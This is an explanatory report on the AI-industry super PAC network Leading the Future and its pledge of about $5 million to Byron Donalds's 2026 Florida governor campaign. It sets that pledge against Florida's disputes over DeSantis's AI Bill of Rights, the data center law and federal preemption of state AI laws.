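# Leading the Future's $5 million backing of Byron Donalds for Florida governor

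## Who are Leading the Future and Byron Donalds?

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees launched in August 2025 by investors and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) to elect candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Byron Donalds is a Republican congressman from Naples, Florida, who ran for governor in 2026 and narrowly won. In February 2026 the network pledged about $5 million to help elect him, its first move in a state-level race. It could spend that much on one candidate because campaign finance law treats a gift to a candidate very differently from an advertisement on the candidate's behalf.

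### Super PACs, campaigns and Florida political committees

Leading the Future's main committee is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs date from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*. The Congressional Research Service, in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, traces super PACs to a later, related case, *SpeechNow*, and to action by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

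Individuals, companies, unions and other committees may give to a super PAC, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The super PAC must report its donors, although a donor can be an organization that keeps its own funders private. It may not spend money, including on advertising, in cooperation with a candidate or at a candidate's suggestion, according to the FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*.

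A candidate's own campaign faces much tighter limits. In Florida, nobody except a political party may give a candidate for statewide office more than $3,000 per election. This limit appears in the official statute, the Florida Senate's *106.08 Contributions; limitations on* (2024), and in a law firm's copy of the current text, Syfert's *Florida Statute 106.08* (2026). The primary and general elections count separately, so a donor can give $6,000 to a candidate who runs in both.

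A Florida political committee is a third kind of body. It registers under state law and may take contributions of any size and spend them on state races. Under the Florida Senate's *106.011 Definitions* (2025), an organization, or any two people acting together, can qualify by raising or spending more than $500 in a year to elect or defeat candidates. The $3,000 limit does not apply to the committee's donors because it covers money given to a candidate, and the committee is legally separate from the candidate. The Florida Division of Elections' *Political Committee Handbook* (2026) lists one exception, for committees that campaign on constitutional amendments proposed by initiative.

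A committee can give a candidate for governor up to $3,000 per election, like anyone else. If it plans an advertisement with the candidate's staff or republishes the campaign's own material, the state counts the cost as a contribution to the candidate, subject to the same limit. Donors also may not earmark a contribution to pass through a committee to someone else. The committee can spend any amount on advertisements it produces on its own.

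Major candidates in Florida also set up political committees alongside their campaigns because the committees can accept larger sums (News4JAX, 2026). Donalds's committee, Friends of Byron Donalds, had raised $40.8 million by mid-January 2026. That included $1 million from the Seminole Tribe of Florida, more than 300 times what the tribe could have given his campaign for one election. An outside group can give to a candidate's committee or use its own, as Leading the Future did with American Mission Florida.

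### Who pays for Leading the Future

Two political consultants, one Republican and one Democratic, run the network. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Josh Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and former Governor Andrew Cuomo. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported at the launch that the network would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, a list that did not include Florida.

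Nearly all of Leading the Future's disclosed money comes from one firm and one couple. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, gave $25 million in August 2025 and another $25 million in February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. Press accounts often list the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as donors of $12.5 million apiece in each round. This is the same money, since Leading the Future attributed half of the firm's gift to each founder in its FEC filings. The super PAC's only other contributor in 2025 was Perplexity, an AI search company, which gave $100,000. OpenAI itself gave nothing to the super PAC that year.

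The super PAC passes money to affiliates, which buy most of the advertising. American Mission supports Republicans and Think Big supports Democrats. Each also had a relatively small donor of its own in 2025. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale's company, Lonsdale Enterprises, gave American Mission $250,000, and the investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000. In October 2026, another super PAC, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates friendly to data centers.

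The remaining arm, Build American AI, is a nonprofit, and much less about it is public. According to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, such a group does not have to disclose its donors. It can run "issue ads" that praise or criticize a named candidate's record on AI, and as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat," it only has to give the government an annual report of its total income.

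That gap in disclosure makes the network's size hard to determine. At the end of January 2026, its leaders announced that the whole network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. The super PAC itself reported $50.3 million in receipts for 2025, including about $200,000 in bank interest. Contributions made up $50.1 million of that. Adding the $750,000 in outside gifts to the two party affiliates brings total contributions to about $50.85 million, in line with the $50.8 million in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

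In April 2026, Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* that the network said it had raised more than $140 million to date. The super PAC alone had raised $75.5 million by then, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and had $51.1 million in the bank at the end of March, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

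| | The network's own claim | Super PAC's receipts reported to the FEC |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | $125 million | $50.3 million |
| Launch to spring 2026 | more than $140 million | $75.5 million |

No public record accounts for the difference. Some of it may be money that donors gave to Build American AI. NOTUS reported that the super PAC itself sent the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, but this conflicts with the filing, which shows total spending of $11.04 million, $10 million of which went to American Mission and Think Big. Some of the difference may also be pledges. The organizers presented Leading the Future as a $100 million effort in August 2025, when the super PAC had received $25.1 million. Between January and April 2026, the claimed total may have grown by little more than $15 million, although the super PAC alone took in $25 million. This could be because the January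 figure already included pledges, but "more than $140 million" is too imprecise to confirm it.

Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and Perplexity had given the super PAC $75.1 million by February, and the disclosed total hardly changed afterwards. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network, still listed contributions at $75.1 million in December 2026.

### The Fairshake model

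The plan came from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC with Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors, spent heavily in the 2024 elections, and Vlasto was its spokesman before he took on Leading the Future as well. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the industry first built up a very large fund, then spent against candidates who opposed the rules it wanted and gave generously to allies and possible allies in both parties.

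Fairshake's reputation rests on a few races. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary, and Quiroz-Gutierrez credited it with helping defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic. Neither result proves that the money was decisive, but the possibility was enough to worry a politician weighing a vote on crypto. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described the AI donors as drawing on Fairshake's success.

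Leading the Future's federal spending follows the same pattern. Citation Needed counted $37.6 million across 50 races: $18.8 million for Republicans, $10.6 million for Democrats, and $8.2 million against a single Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws. The network spent nothing against any Republican. The count leaves out state races. Among the races it covers, only the campaign against Bores and a $5.2 million effort in South Carolina's Senate race cost more than the $5 million pledged in Florida.

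It was unclear from the start whether a crypto strategy would work for AI. Few voters had strong feelings about crypto regulation, so a well-funded group met little resistance. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Public First, a rival network that backs supporters of AI regulation. He told NOTUS that AI is different because "everyone has a view on" it, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, Sledge found in late October 2026 that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The campaign finance and industry observers he interviewed took this as a sign that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

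### One federal rule or many state ones

The network wants politicians to support a "national regulatory framework" for AI. In practice this means preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can write a rule for the whole country and bar the states from adding to it, and existing state laws on the subject then lose their force.

AI companies have a practical reason to want this, because a developer usually offers the same model in every state. If legislatures impose different duties, the developer has to build separate versions or meet the strictest rule everywhere, so one large state can end up setting policy for the rest. At the launch, Moffatt and Vlasto warned that a "patchwork of regulation" would slow the technology's spread, and they have since argued that delay would help China. A single rule with few duties would also cost companies less to follow than several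 strict ones, and it is easier to lobby one legislature than fifty.

Supporters of letting states regulate AI argue that Congress has been slow and that states have passed protections that do not exist at the federal level. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking enforcement of state AI laws. In April 2026, a group of advocacy organizations urged Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support, citing harm to children, lost jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies.

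Much of the dispute is about what the federal rule would contain. A strict national law could replace state laws and protect the public at least as well. Leading the Future says its framework would protect the safety of "users, families, and communities." Critics have some grounds for doubt. In 2025 both Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. The House passed it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. Efforts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress that year. States therefore kept their power to legislate, and AI companies still had reason to care which governors would be signing or vetoing bills.

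### Donalds and the open seat

Florida's governorship was open because term limits kept Ron DeSantis, the Republican incumbent, from running again. Donalds represents the state's 19th congressional district, on the southwest coast from Fort Myers to Naples. President Donald Trump endorsed him in February 2025, and he announced his candidacy the same month. The FEC sent a warning letter that August because his House re-election campaign was still collecting donations, according to WGCU's *Byron Donalds skirts campaign finance laws in dual bids for Congress, governor* (2025).

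Donalds's main rivals for the Republican nomination were Jay Collins, the lieutenant governor; Paul Renner, a former speaker of the Florida House; and James Fishback, the chief executive of the investment firm Azoria. Donalds was well ahead of them before any AI money arrived. In *Byron Donalds Campaign Boasts $40M War Chest For Gubernatorial Bid*, Costeines cited a poll from before Collins entered the race that showed Donalds at 45 percent and everyone else in single digits.

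His fundraising lead was just as large. In the first quarter of 2026 he raised $22.4 million, more than four times the combined total of his five major rivals from both parties, according to the Miami Herald (2026). WLRN's *Byron Donalds continues fundraising domination in Florida governor's race* (2026) reported that Propel Florida, a group formed to fight Big Tech companies, gave $5 million to Collins's side. Donalds had $65.8 million on hand by then.

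## What did Leading the Future promise, and what reasons did it give?

NBC News reported in early February 2026 that Leading the Future planned to spend about $5 million to help Donalds become governor. Some of the money would buy advertisements supporting him, and the rest would go toward a "long-term, educational effort" about the benefits of AI. The group had not booked any airtime when the story ran.

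Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026) dates the NBC story to about a month before March 4. By February 17, an inaccurate version was circulating. Bakich (2026) wrote in *Byron Donalds Says Parents, Florida Should Lead Regulation of AI* that the super PAC had donated $5 million to Donalds's campaign. It could not have made such a donation because Florida limits gifts to a candidate to $3,000. The state committee that Leading the Future used, American Mission Florida, also had no money until March 4, when the super PAC gave it $3 million, according to Suncoast Searchlight, a Florida news outlet.

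Leading the Future's pledge is not binding, so the group could spend less than it announced or spend the money later. Outsiders can at least check the advertising, because television stations and Florida political committees file records of it.

The educational effort is harder to trace. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, existed to promote the industry's legislative agenda in the states and in Congress, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). If the Florida effort went through it, most of the cost would not appear in a campaign finance report. The group did not answer when a reporter asked in the summer what was happening with the rest of the pledged money, according to Jacksonville Today.

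Donalds's strategist, Ryan Smith, responded to the pledge by talking about both leading in AI and protecting Floridians. On Fox Business that month, Donalds similarly described innovation as a source of growth but said that "we have a responsibility to set clear guardrails." He also said that Florida needed to lead on the issue, whereas Leading the Future wants the federal government to lead.

### The public case

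Speaking for the network, Moffatt justified the pledge by citing AI's economic benefits and Florida's future. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar argument in August, saying Donalds "understands that Florida's future depends on embracing American innovation," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026).

Hunt's sentence could apply to almost any pro-business candidate and does not mention regulation. The group's formal mission is more pointed. It is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI, and to oppose the people who support those policies, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In late January, Moffatt and Vlasto had warned lawmakers against "demagoguery" on AI and promised to help candidates who understood what was at stake, NOTUS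 reported.

These statements are good evidence of how the group wanted to present its choice, but weaker evidence of why it chose Donalds, because they leave out what a governor could do for the group. No governor can enact the national framework that Leading the Future wants. Hunt argued that states are the wrong place to make AI policy, telling Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, that it is "very difficult" to protect people and foster innovation "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion." Yet Moffatt said in April that states "play a critical role in getting this right."

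The two positions are compatible if the group wants state officials who will hold back from regulating AI while Congress decides. A governor can veto an AI bill or decline to propose one. That mattered more in Florida than in most Republican states because DeSantis was pushing his own AI legislation, and his successor would have to decide whether to continue. The group also had some reason to think Donalds would be sympathetic. Insurance Journal reported that he had endorsed a light-touch federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires, although he had also spoken in favor of DeSantis's approach to protecting children.

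### A larger footprint in Florida

An unnamed source gave NBC News a more practical reason, saying the industry wanted a larger footprint in Florida. It is unclear whether the source meant companies and data centers or political influence.

The group's later actions fit the political meaning. American Mission Florida registered with the state in February, which gave the network a permanent organization for Florida races. In April the network endorsed three Republican members of the Florida House: Speaker Daniel Perez, Sam Garrison and Fiona McFarland. The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative races* (2026) listed them among the network's first 18 endorsements for state legislatures. The network would not have needed to endorse them if it cared only about who became governor.

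The Perez endorsement came about a week before he announced that the House would not take up DeSantis's AI safeguards in a special session, according to *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026). But a source close to the House leadership had already told Mitchell's outlet that Perez opposed the bill because he thought the federal government should lead, so the endorsement looks more like support for an ally than the cause of his decision.

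The timing of the Donalds pledge raises a similar suspicion. It became public during the legislature's regular session, while DeSantis's bill was still alive, and $5 million for the likely next governor might have reminded lawmakers that the industry rewards politicians who support it. The evidence is only circumstantial, and Donalds, a member of Congress, had no vote in the Florida legislature. There is also a more ordinary possible explanation for the timing, since the group had said at the end of January that it would announce new targets "in the near future," and the Republican primary was in August.

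### An early bet on the favorite

Outside observers mostly saw the backing as an attempt to buy access. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, told Insurance Journal that the AI groups "agree money gets you in the room." Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, said interest groups give because they want influence with the person they expect to win. Both spoke in August, after a rival AI group had also begun advertising for Donalds, so they were describing both groups' efforts to win his attention. Neither claimed inside knowledge of Leading the Future's February decision.

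Their reading still explains, as the public case does not, why Leading the Future would back a candidate who did not need the help. Donalds already had a large lead in the polls, and his own committee had raised about eight times the sum the group was offering. Money is more likely to change the result in a close race, and the group knew how to find such races. In April it pledged $1.5 million across three Republican congressional primaries, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, where Fox News judged that outside spending "could prove decisive."

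The best-supported motive proposed by people outside the group is access to a probable governor, though this is still an inference from Donalds's odds of winning and from how interest groups usually behave. It is compatible with the group's own account, since a donor can believe a candidate is good for the industry and also want access to him. Donalds's campaign rejected the idea that the money could sway him.

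### The quarrel with the White House

Donalds was also President Trump's candidate, and Leading the Future had recently been in trouble with Trump's staff. In October 2025, NBC News reported that the White House was angry at the network and its donors. It objected that the organizers had launched the network without consulting the administration, that their support for both parties could help Democrats win back seats in Congress, and that Vlasto had worked for Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. A White House official told NBC that a group run by Schumer "acolytes" would not have the president's blessing, and that donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world."

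The quarrel was about party loyalty, because the two sides largely agreed on AI policy. Axios noted that same month that the network, like Trump, opposed differing state rules. Andreessen and Brockman were also major backers of Trump, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* Their interests were even closer in Florida, since the White House was lobbying against DeSantis's bill at the time.

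Relations had eased by February but were not warm. At the end of March, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched a separate pro-AI group called Innovation Council Action, which claimed to have $100 million. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, publicly welcomed it. Transformer described the new group as a solution to the problem that Leading the Future also supported Democrats. If the White House had been satisfied with Leading the Future, its allies would have had less reason to build an alternative. By June, the new group had done little. Transformer found no election spending in federal and state records, and a video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views.

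It is reasonable to infer that Leading the Future backed Donalds partly to repair its relationship with Trump, but the group's stated reasons concern Florida and the economy and do not mention the president. Trump had endorsed Donalds a year earlier, so backing him was one of the clearest ways to show goodwill. The advertisements that followed focused on that endorsement and did not mention AI. Some of the group's later choices also support this inference. Trump had endorsed two of the three congressional candidates it announced in early April. In Kansas it supported Ty Masterson for governor, as did veterans of the main super PAC behind Trump's 2024 campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trumpworld gets behind Ty Masterson in Kansas governor’s race*.

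This pattern has a simpler explanation. Trump's endorsement helps so much in a Republican primary that a donor who only wanted to back winners would pick many of the same people. The group also kept backing Democrats, which had angered the White House. In May it endorsed three more for the House, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. If the Donalds pledge was meant to placate the White House, the group still hadn't made the concession the White House had asked for.

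### Was it the group's first state-level race?

The evidence supports the claim that Florida was Leading the Future's first state-level race. At the end of January, the group told NOTUS that it had entered only two races, both for Congress. It supported Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk, in Texas and opposed Bores in New York. The story about its backing of Donalds appeared within weeks.

Leading the Future planned to work in state politics from the start. Its launch announcement in August 2025 described state and federal political committees, along with nonprofits that would develop policy and score legislators' records, according to Future Caucus, an organization that works with young lawmakers. Florida was not on the organizers' initial list of states, so the race and Donalds, the favorite, are more likely to have prompted the pledge than a long-standing plan for the state.

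"First" applies only to this network, since other AI money had already gone into state politics. By January, Meta and Google had created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for legislative races in that state. Jenkins reported that by August technology companies had put more than $20 million into state-level races around the country, most of it from Meta and Google.

Leading the Future entered other state contests after Florida. Its 18 legislative endorsements in April covered eight states and all went to Republicans, though the group said a Democratic list would follow. In the Kansas governor's race, it spent $800,000 on Masterson, compared with the $5 million it had promised to spend on Donalds. Masterson won the Republican nomination in August.

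## What was Florida's fight over AI regulation about?

Florida Republicans spent the first half of 2026 arguing over two AI bills that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted. One was the AI Bill of Rights, a set of consumer and child protections. The Senate passed it twice, but the House never gave it a hearing. The other bill covered the electricity, water and land that large data centers use. Both chambers passed a weaker version than DeSantis had sought, and he signed it in May.

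### What a governor can do about AI

A Florida governor can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The governor can also call lawmakers into a special session and choose its subjects. Under the state constitution, lawmakers can then take up another subject only if two-thirds of each chamber agree, according to the Executive Office of the Governor's *Proclamation*.

But a governor cannot make either chamber vote. DeSantis had the Senate's support and tried again in a special session, and he still got no AI law. A governor can stop AI regulation more easily than pass it, because he can veto a bill without a vote in either chamber.

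That suited Leading the Future, although in 2026 the House was already blocking state AI regulation under its speaker, Daniel Perez. Sam Garrison, the Republican in line to succeed him after the November elections, also wanted the federal government to lead, according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). A sympathetic governor would help the group if a later House changed its mind.

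### The AI Bill of Rights

DeSantis announced his proposal in early December 2025, and Senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed it as Senate Bill (SB) 482 on December 22. The bill began with a list of 12 rights, including parents' right to control their children's use of AI and people's right to know whether they are talking to a human or a machine.

The list had little legal force. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), the version that senators passed, let residents exercise these rights only "in accordance with existing law," and the list created no new ones. It included a right to know whether political advertisements used AI, but the bill added no new labeling rule. A 2024 law already required a disclaimer on some deceptive advertisements, such as a fabricated video meant to hurt a candidate.

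**Companion chatbots and minors.** The strictest binding rules covered companion chatbots, which the bill defined as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempted customer service bots, classroom tools, simple voice assistants, and video game and theme park bots that stay on topic. The rules could apply to products that weren't marketed as companions, so a general-purpose chatbot with a memory might have qualified.

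Anyone under 18 would have needed a parent's consent to hold a companion chatbot account. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) described this as a ban on companion chatbots for minors, but parents could have allowed them. A parent who consented could have read every conversation, limited the hours of use and blocked contact with other users. The platform would have had to alert the parent if the child expressed a wish to hurt themselves or someone else. If the parent or child asked to close the account, the platform would have had to do so within 10 business days and delete the child's personal information.

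The bill would have required chatbots to remind young users, at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour after that, that the chatbot was not human and that they should take a break. Platforms would also have had to take reasonable steps to prevent "material harmful to minors," which in Florida law means sexual material. The bill relied mainly on the alerts to parents to address self-harm. It did not require companies to keep a protocol for preventing suicide-related content or to refer users at risk to crisis services. California's chatbot law requires both, though it requires reminders only every three hours, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026).

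Adults would have received hourly notices too. Anyone offering a bot to people in Florida would have had to tell users that they were not talking to a human, unless only a company's own employees used the bot for internal work. This rule would have covered customer service chatbots, which were exempt from the companion rules.

**Likeness.** Florida already prohibits using a person's name or image in advertising or trade without consent. SB 482 would have explicitly extended this to likenesses made with generative AI. The person could sue to stop the use and recover damages, including the royalty he or she would reasonably have earned. After the person's death, a spouse or child could give or refuse consent. News reports could still include AI-generated images if they acknowledged doubts about their authenticity.

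**Data.** AI companies could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless they had removed whatever could reasonably identify the user. The definition of an AI company covered any business that "implements artificial intelligence technology," whatever its size, while Florida's 2023 privacy law is limited to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Senators later added an exception for disclosures that federal law allows, according to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

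**Schools and government contracts.** Schools had to notify parents before giving students an AI teaching tool and let them opt out. Before sixth grade, students could use these tools only under staff supervision, for translation or because of a disability. State and local agencies could not buy AI from companies with certain ties to China, Russia or five other countries.

The state attorney general's office would have enforced the chatbot, disclosure and data rules. It could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, five times the usual maximum under Florida's consumer protection law. A chatbot platform with a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless violations could also have faced punitive damages. The office could instead have given a company 45 days to fix a problem, unless a chatbot platform had knowingly disregarded a user's age. If a companion chatbot platform knowingly or recklessly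 broke the rules, families could have sued it for up to $10,000 on a child's behalf.

These penalties closely resemble those in Florida's 2024 law restricting children's social media accounts. Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice, challenged that law in federal court. A district judge blocked it in June 2025, but in November an appeals court let the state enforce it while the appeal continued. SB 482 would probably have faced a similar challenge.

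### The data center law

The data center bill, SB 484, mainly aims to keep households from paying for the power that large data centers need. It does not regulate AI products. According to the Florida Senate's official summary, *Data Centers*, the Public Service Commission must ensure that very large electricity users pay their own cost of service. If one of them fails to pay, the utility cannot pass the loss on to its other customers. Utilities had until October 1, 2026, to file rates that meet these requirements. A customer cannot avoid the rules by splitting its demand at one site, and utilities must remain able to interrupt its service in an emergency.

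Large data centers also need a separate type of water permit. Water authorities can require them to use some reclaimed water, and a company that wants to modify its permit has to apply as if for a new one. Cities and counties keep their authority over planning and land development, and developers cannot avoid it by claiming the separate treatment that state law gives electric substations.

The law limits secrecy less than its sponsor, Senator Bryan Avila, first proposed. His original bill prohibited government agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about possible data centers, according to a staff analysis by the Florida Senate (2026). The final law lets a developer keep its plans confidential for 12 months but removes the option to extend this for another 12 months.

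The House also softened the electricity rules. Its rewrite made certain ratemaking tools optional for regulators, according to a Florida Senate staff summary. Kiowa County Press' *Florida has new law regulating AI data centers* reported that the Senate, unlike the House, had been willing to give DeSantis the bill he wanted. The law also orders an independent study of data centers' effects, which will go to DeSantis's successor and is due by July 1, 2027.

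### How one bill passed and the other died

The Florida Senate's legislative records, *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026) and *Data Centers* (2026), show that the House treated the two bills differently. Neither bill met opposition in Senate committees.

| | AI Bill of Rights (SB 482) | Data centers (SB 484) | Special-session AI bill (SB 2-D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | December 22, 2025 | January 9, 2026 | April 24, 2026 |
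| First Senate vote | 35–2, March 4 | 37–0, February 26 | 37–1, April 28 |
| House | No vote | 92–16, March 11 | No vote |
| Final Senate vote | None | 31–6, March 13 | None |
| Outcome | Died March 13 | Signed May 7 | Died April 29 |

The House had its own version of the AI Bill of Rights, HB 1395, sponsored by Representative Alex Rizo. It had to pass four committees, but none took it up, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). The bill had already stalled without a hearing by the middle of the session, when NBC News reported Leading the Future's pledge to back Donalds.

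DeSantis tried again in April. He had already called a special session to redraw the state's congressional districts, and on April 15 he added AI and vaccine exemptions to its agenda. Minutes after the session opened on April 28, Perez told members that the House would not take up either subject because no representative had filed a bill on them. The Senate passed the AI bill anyway that afternoon, and it died in a House subcommittee the next day.

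Erin Grall, a Republican from Vero Beach, was the only senator to vote against the AI bill both times, and she thought it was too weak. In March she tried to require schools to get a parent's permission before giving a child an AI tool, instead of letting parents opt out. In April she objected that the bill did not let people sue, WLRN reported. The version that passed in March did let families sue companion chatbot platforms, and Senate President Ben Albritton had promised an identical bill for April. Her objection applies better to the disclosure and data rules, which only the state could enforce.

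### The case for a Florida law

Supporters mostly based their case on harm to children. Leek said senators had heard "devastating testimony" from parents whose children had suffered after talking to companion chatbots. He also objected to the product itself, telling the Senate that there was "an inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain relationships that users believe are real, and that it was worse when the user was a child or vulnerable adult, according to *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* (Caputo, 2026). Albritton made a more modest case. He said he did not want to stand in the way of technology, but that people had a right to know whether they were communicating with a person or a computer.

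DeSantis had broader worries about AI. At a February roundtable, he criticized advocates who "almost relish" the prospect of AI displacing people and running society. Days before the special session, he cited a shooting at Florida State University while urging the House to act, according to Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026).

The fight was also about who would act if Florida did not. Leek warned that anyone counting on Congress should expect to wait "a very long time," according to WPTV's *Not dead yet AI protections bill may return*. Anna Eskamani, a Democratic representative from Orlando, agreed that Congress would not act and blamed the influence of technology companies and the White House. In 2025, Congress neither blocked state AI laws nor passed a comprehensive law of its own, which gave their view some support.

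DeSantis also claimed to have the public on his side, predicting that voters would ask House members why they were "siding with big tech against the people of this state." The lopsided Senate votes show that politicians of both parties were comfortable supporting the bill, but they do not measure public opinion. In its coverage of the dispute, The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, cited a poll of Utah voters by the Institute for Family Studies, whose technology director criticized the White House's opposition to such laws. The Utah voters wanted AI companies to answer for harms to children, and Trump voters among them said they were more likely to support candidates who opposed preemption. Florida voters, whom the poll did not cover, may well have felt the same way.

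### The case for a national rule

"We want to protect children too," Perez said of DeSantis in April. But he argued that AI was a matter of national security and too big for one state, and he expected Congress to address it "soon." In February, he told reporters that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech." *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (Caputo, 2026) quotes him warning against "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence" in a television interview before the special session.

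The House could pass the data center law, SB 484, and still insist that Washington should regulate chatbots, because utility rates, water permits and land use are local matters even when the customer is an AI company.

The industry group CCIA (2026) made more specific objections in a January letter to the Senate, arguing that vague definitions and large penalties would lead companies to limit features or withdraw services. It predicted that many platforms would exclude minors, who use AI tools for schoolwork and creative projects and have a constitutional right to access information. The group also raised concerns about teenagers' privacy, since parents would have been able to read everything a child wrote to a companion chatbot.

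CCIA was responding to the original bill, which the Senate later rewrote, but some of the group's complaints still apply to the final version. The data rule covered almost any business using AI, and the bill did not define "knowing or reckless." The prediction about minors is also plausible, because a platform facing $50,000 per violation might decide that young users were not worth the risk. Opponents considered that a drawback, though someone who shares Leek's view of companion chatbots might welcome it.

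CCIA objected that the bill's likeness provisions could make AI companies liable for what their customers did. The new ban applied to whoever publicly used a person's likeness for commercial purposes, which would usually be the customer. But Florida law protects broadcasters and publishers that unknowingly run an advertisement using someone's likeness without consent, and SB 482 gave AI toolmakers no similar protection.

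The White House also said a national rule could protect children. Its draft framework for Congress would require AI services to protect children from harm and give parents more control, The Daily Signal reported. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the outlet that the country needed one framework, "not a 50-state patchwork." The draft was only a template for legislation, so it did not protect children in Florida while the state waited.

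### Trump's order and the lobbying of Florida officials

Perez repeatedly cited Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on December 11, 2025. Trump had announced it three days earlier, as the House began a week of AI hearings that Perez had organized. The clash with DeSantis soon overshadowed the hearings, according to Route Fifty's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025).

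The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to review those laws. States with "onerous" rules could lose some federal money, which WGCU identified as funding for high-speed internet. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a national law for Congress. DeSantis argued that only Congress could preempt state AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. Because the order did not cancel any state law, Florida could still pass SB 482, but it risked a lawsuit or lost funding.

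It is less clear whether the administration would have challenged a child-safety law. A White House official told The Daily Signal that the administration supports AI regulation that protects minors, and cited a passage in the order to that effect. But that passage applied only to the proposal for Congress, as the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* pointed out. It did not shield state laws from the task force or the funding conditions. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had written that preemption would spare "generally applicable" state laws, such as those requiring online platforms to protect children from predators. SB 482 applied specifically to AI, so that exception might not have covered it.

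The administration also worked against the bill directly. Sacks and Taylor Budowich, by then an outside political adviser, both contacted state officials to oppose DeSantis's plan, according to the NBC News story copied in NBC News Clone's *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million*. NBC relied on one unnamed source and did not identify the officials. The Daily Signal, also citing unnamed sources, separately reported that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff. The White House official called any reporting that the administration opposed protections for minors "fatally flawed."

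The evidence is firmer in Utah, where the White House sent a letter calling a Republican's AI bill "unfixable." Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that the bill died and that its supporters blamed the letter. The letter makes the Florida accounts more believable because it shows the administration was willing to oppose AI laws in Republican states.

White House support probably made it easier for Perez to refuse Florida's AI bill, a popular-sounding child-safety measure, but he had enough reasons to refuse it anyway. He already opposed the bill before the White House contacted him, according to a source close to the House leadership. He had also been feuding with DeSantis since becoming speaker, and on the day he rejected the AI bill he also rejected the governor's vaccine proposal, which had nothing to do with AI. Relations between the House and Senate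 were so poor in March that they had barely begun to negotiate a budget.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

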